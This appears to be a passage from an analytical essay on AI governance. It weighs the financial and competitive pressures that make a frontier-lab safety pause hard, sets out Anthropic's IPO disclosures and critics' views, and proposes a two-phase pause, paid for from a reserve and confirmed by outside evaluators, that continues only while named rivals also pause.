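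| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A +$30 billion, B +$30 billion | A −$18 billion, B +$42 billion |
| A continues | A +$42 billion, B −$18 billion | Nothing for either |

Each lab does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue, although both would rather pause together. The table includes no penalty from funders. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison. It reported that the staff who signed July's open letter acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure".

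### What Anthropic tells investors about its rivals

Anthropic warned in its draft IPO filing that safety measures could slow its gains against less constrained rivals, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026, Reuters). It also said that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and that a lab can stay among the leaders only by bringing out models in a "continuous and overlapping cadence". By that account, Anthropic would lose its place at the frontier if it left a long gap between models.

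In the draft, Anthropic also described safety work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and said it competes with chips and staff for limited funds. The company had separately disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. But it told investors it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI, which would make safety less of a handicap than the rest of the filing implies.

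thezvi, who concluded that Anthropic would slow down only with the whole industry, also found that it plays down how much it would pay for safety. He thinks its core business plan is "closing the loop", and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for a future in which AI agents become capable enough to build and train models themselves.

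If he is right, Anthropic's restraint would fall on the part of the business it can least afford to slow. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, it explained that the slowdown was meant for models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones. That position is coherent, since the company sees the gravest danger in such models. But it also postpones the most expensive part of Anthropic's promise until its rivals are close to having such models too.

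If Anthropic paused by holding back a better research model, its safety research would slow along with its capabilities work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that Claude models increasingly perform the company's research, "including our safety research".

A prospectus is a poor guide to what a company would do in an emergency because lawyers write it to protect the company from lawsuits. In Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, says that approved disclosures limit Anthropic's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. A careful lawyer would warn that safety could reduce market share even if the managers did not intend to accept that loss.

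### The case for spending a lead on safety

The invented figures also support a more hopeful conclusion, that A should pause until its lead is gone and then resume. While A is ahead, each month of pausing costs $1 billion and adds safety worth $2 billion, so a three-month lead justifies a three-month pause. A needs patient funders to do this, because the $8 billion penalty would otherwise outweigh the gain.

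Anthropic could afford such a pause. Based on the contract schedule, three months without new training would cost it about $11 billion, less than a twentieth of what it held after the listing. The company has already delayed its next model by six weeks, which disproved, on a small scale, some analysts' prediction to Reuters that no leading lab would slow down at the risk of giving rivals an advantage.

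Short delays can also produce concrete results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters, dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun replacing outside software with its own. A lab can finish this sort of work in weeks or months. Amodei hopes for a longer delay. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes him as writing that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. No lab has a lead that long, and he was proposing that the industry slow down together.

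Amodei also disputes that restraint always weakens a lab. He tells recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If that is true, the practice puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it seems to, because it attracts staff and rivals soon adopt it too. The evidence is his own account of hiring. There is no comparable evidence that customers would stay with an older model because its maker was careful.

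He concedes that this influence works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy draws other labs into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. The objection matters for financing, because a lab that needs a lead before it can pause will sign the computing contracts that make pausing expensive. It can also use that lead only once. If Anthropic uses its lead this winter and discovers a dangerous behaviour in the spring, a rival will already have caught up when it has to respond.

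### Combining the structures

No arrangement in the comparison does well on all five questions, but some could be combined to make up for each other's weaknesses. A foundation or trust could supply directors willing to pause, a reserve could cover the lab's expenses, and a clause signed by investors could keep them from interfering. Those three would address pressure from funders, but pressure from rivals requires something else, such as a trigger that extends the pause when other labs stop too.

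One design would divide a pause into two phases. The lab would commit to a first phase of up to three months, whatever its rivals did, and pay for it from the reserve. After that, it would stay paused only while the rivals it had named also paused, and each lab would have to let outside evaluators confirm that it had stopped training.

If A resumes as soon as B does, B can no longer collect $42 billion by continuing alone. It has to choose between a joint pause worth $30 billion and a race that gains it nothing. B could still cheat until A noticed, gaining $5 billion a month from A's customers and $2 billion a month from the safety of A's pause. Cheating would pay only if it stayed hidden for more than about four months, so the evaluators would not need to catch it immediately.

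Anthropic has already said something similar without binding itself. In June it supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). A contract with its own trust, of the kind Delaware has allowed since 2024, could turn this into an obligation. The trustees could then enforce it, which their power to choose directors does not let them do.

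Choosing which rivals to include would be difficult. If the list included Chinese labs, any of them could prevent the second phase by carrying on. If it included only American labs, the pause would use up America's lead over China. Amodei generally puts that lead at no more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A lead of that length would still allow a much longer pause than any American lab could manage alone.

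Verification has improved over the past year but is still limited. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR researchers estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can therefore estimate a lab's pace if it gives them access. Detecting a training run that a lab wants to hide is much harder. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than occasional decisions to slow down.

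As Amodei has warned, competition law is another obstacle. Separate clauses in each lab's contracts might look less like an agreement among competitors, but a court could disagree if the labs had discussed the wording.

Money would still matter in a joint pause, though less than if one lab paused alone. Customers would have no better model to switch to, so revenue would hold up. Labs would still be bound by their computing contracts, and suppliers might be less willing to release them because the other large buyers of training capacity would have stopped too. A joint pause would also last only as long as its poorest member could pay for it. OpenAI would probably run out of money first, so Anthropic's much longer runway would be of limited use unless OpenAI also had a reserve.

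### The charge that the structures mainly raise money

A pledge that depends on rivals is also very easy to make. The State of Brand, a commentary site, makes this criticism of Anthropic's offer to pause if other developers verifiably did the same. It argues that the systems for verifying a pause do not exist, and that Anthropic concedes they could take well over a decade to build. It therefore sees no real constraint on the company in the months around its listing, and calls the pledge "excellent copy for a prospectus". The criticism is fair to the June statement, but it would have less force against a pledge with an unconditional first phase, which the lab would have to carry out whatever anyone else did.

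The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the alarm from insiders might be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approached the stock market, Dagens PS reported. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic emphasises its attention to safety when courting business customers. PitchBook, which advises investors, gives governance a fifth of the weight in the scorecard in its *Anthropic* (2026), where Anthropic came first among five frontier labs with 8.2 out of 10.

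The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers mixed evidence. An outside rating of Anthropic's safety policy fell to "weak" in 2025, and the company gained more than $900 billion in value while that rating was public. It dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. A cynic can conclude that the safety promises were for show. It looks more likely that investors gave them little weight, perhaps because they expected no long pause. If the promises had drawn investors, weakening them should have hurt the price.

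Investors object when a structure threatens their returns. They made billions of dollars conditional on OpenAI's restructuring, which removed the profit caps. Nobody is known to have demanded that Anthropic abolish its trust, which has never publicly cost a shareholder any money. Investors may accept a structure without complaint because they don't expect it to constrain the company, but Anthropic's investors may also have believed in the mission or wanted the shares badly enough to accept the terms.

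The market's reaction to restraint does not settle which structures would hold. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's September essay, according to Dagens PS. Yet Anthropic's own shares closed 15.9% higher on the day he announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI, though other coverage reported a rise less than half as large. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter co-led one of Anthropic's funding rounds, had said in September that "the market knows how to price risk". Investors may have expected a six-week delay to cost Anthropic almost nothing.

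A structure that helps a lab raise money can also help it pause, if the lab uses the money to pay for the pause. If Anthropic locked away the $25 billion that a six-month pause would cost, about a fifth of what the listing and private sale raised, that would answer its critics much better than another promise.
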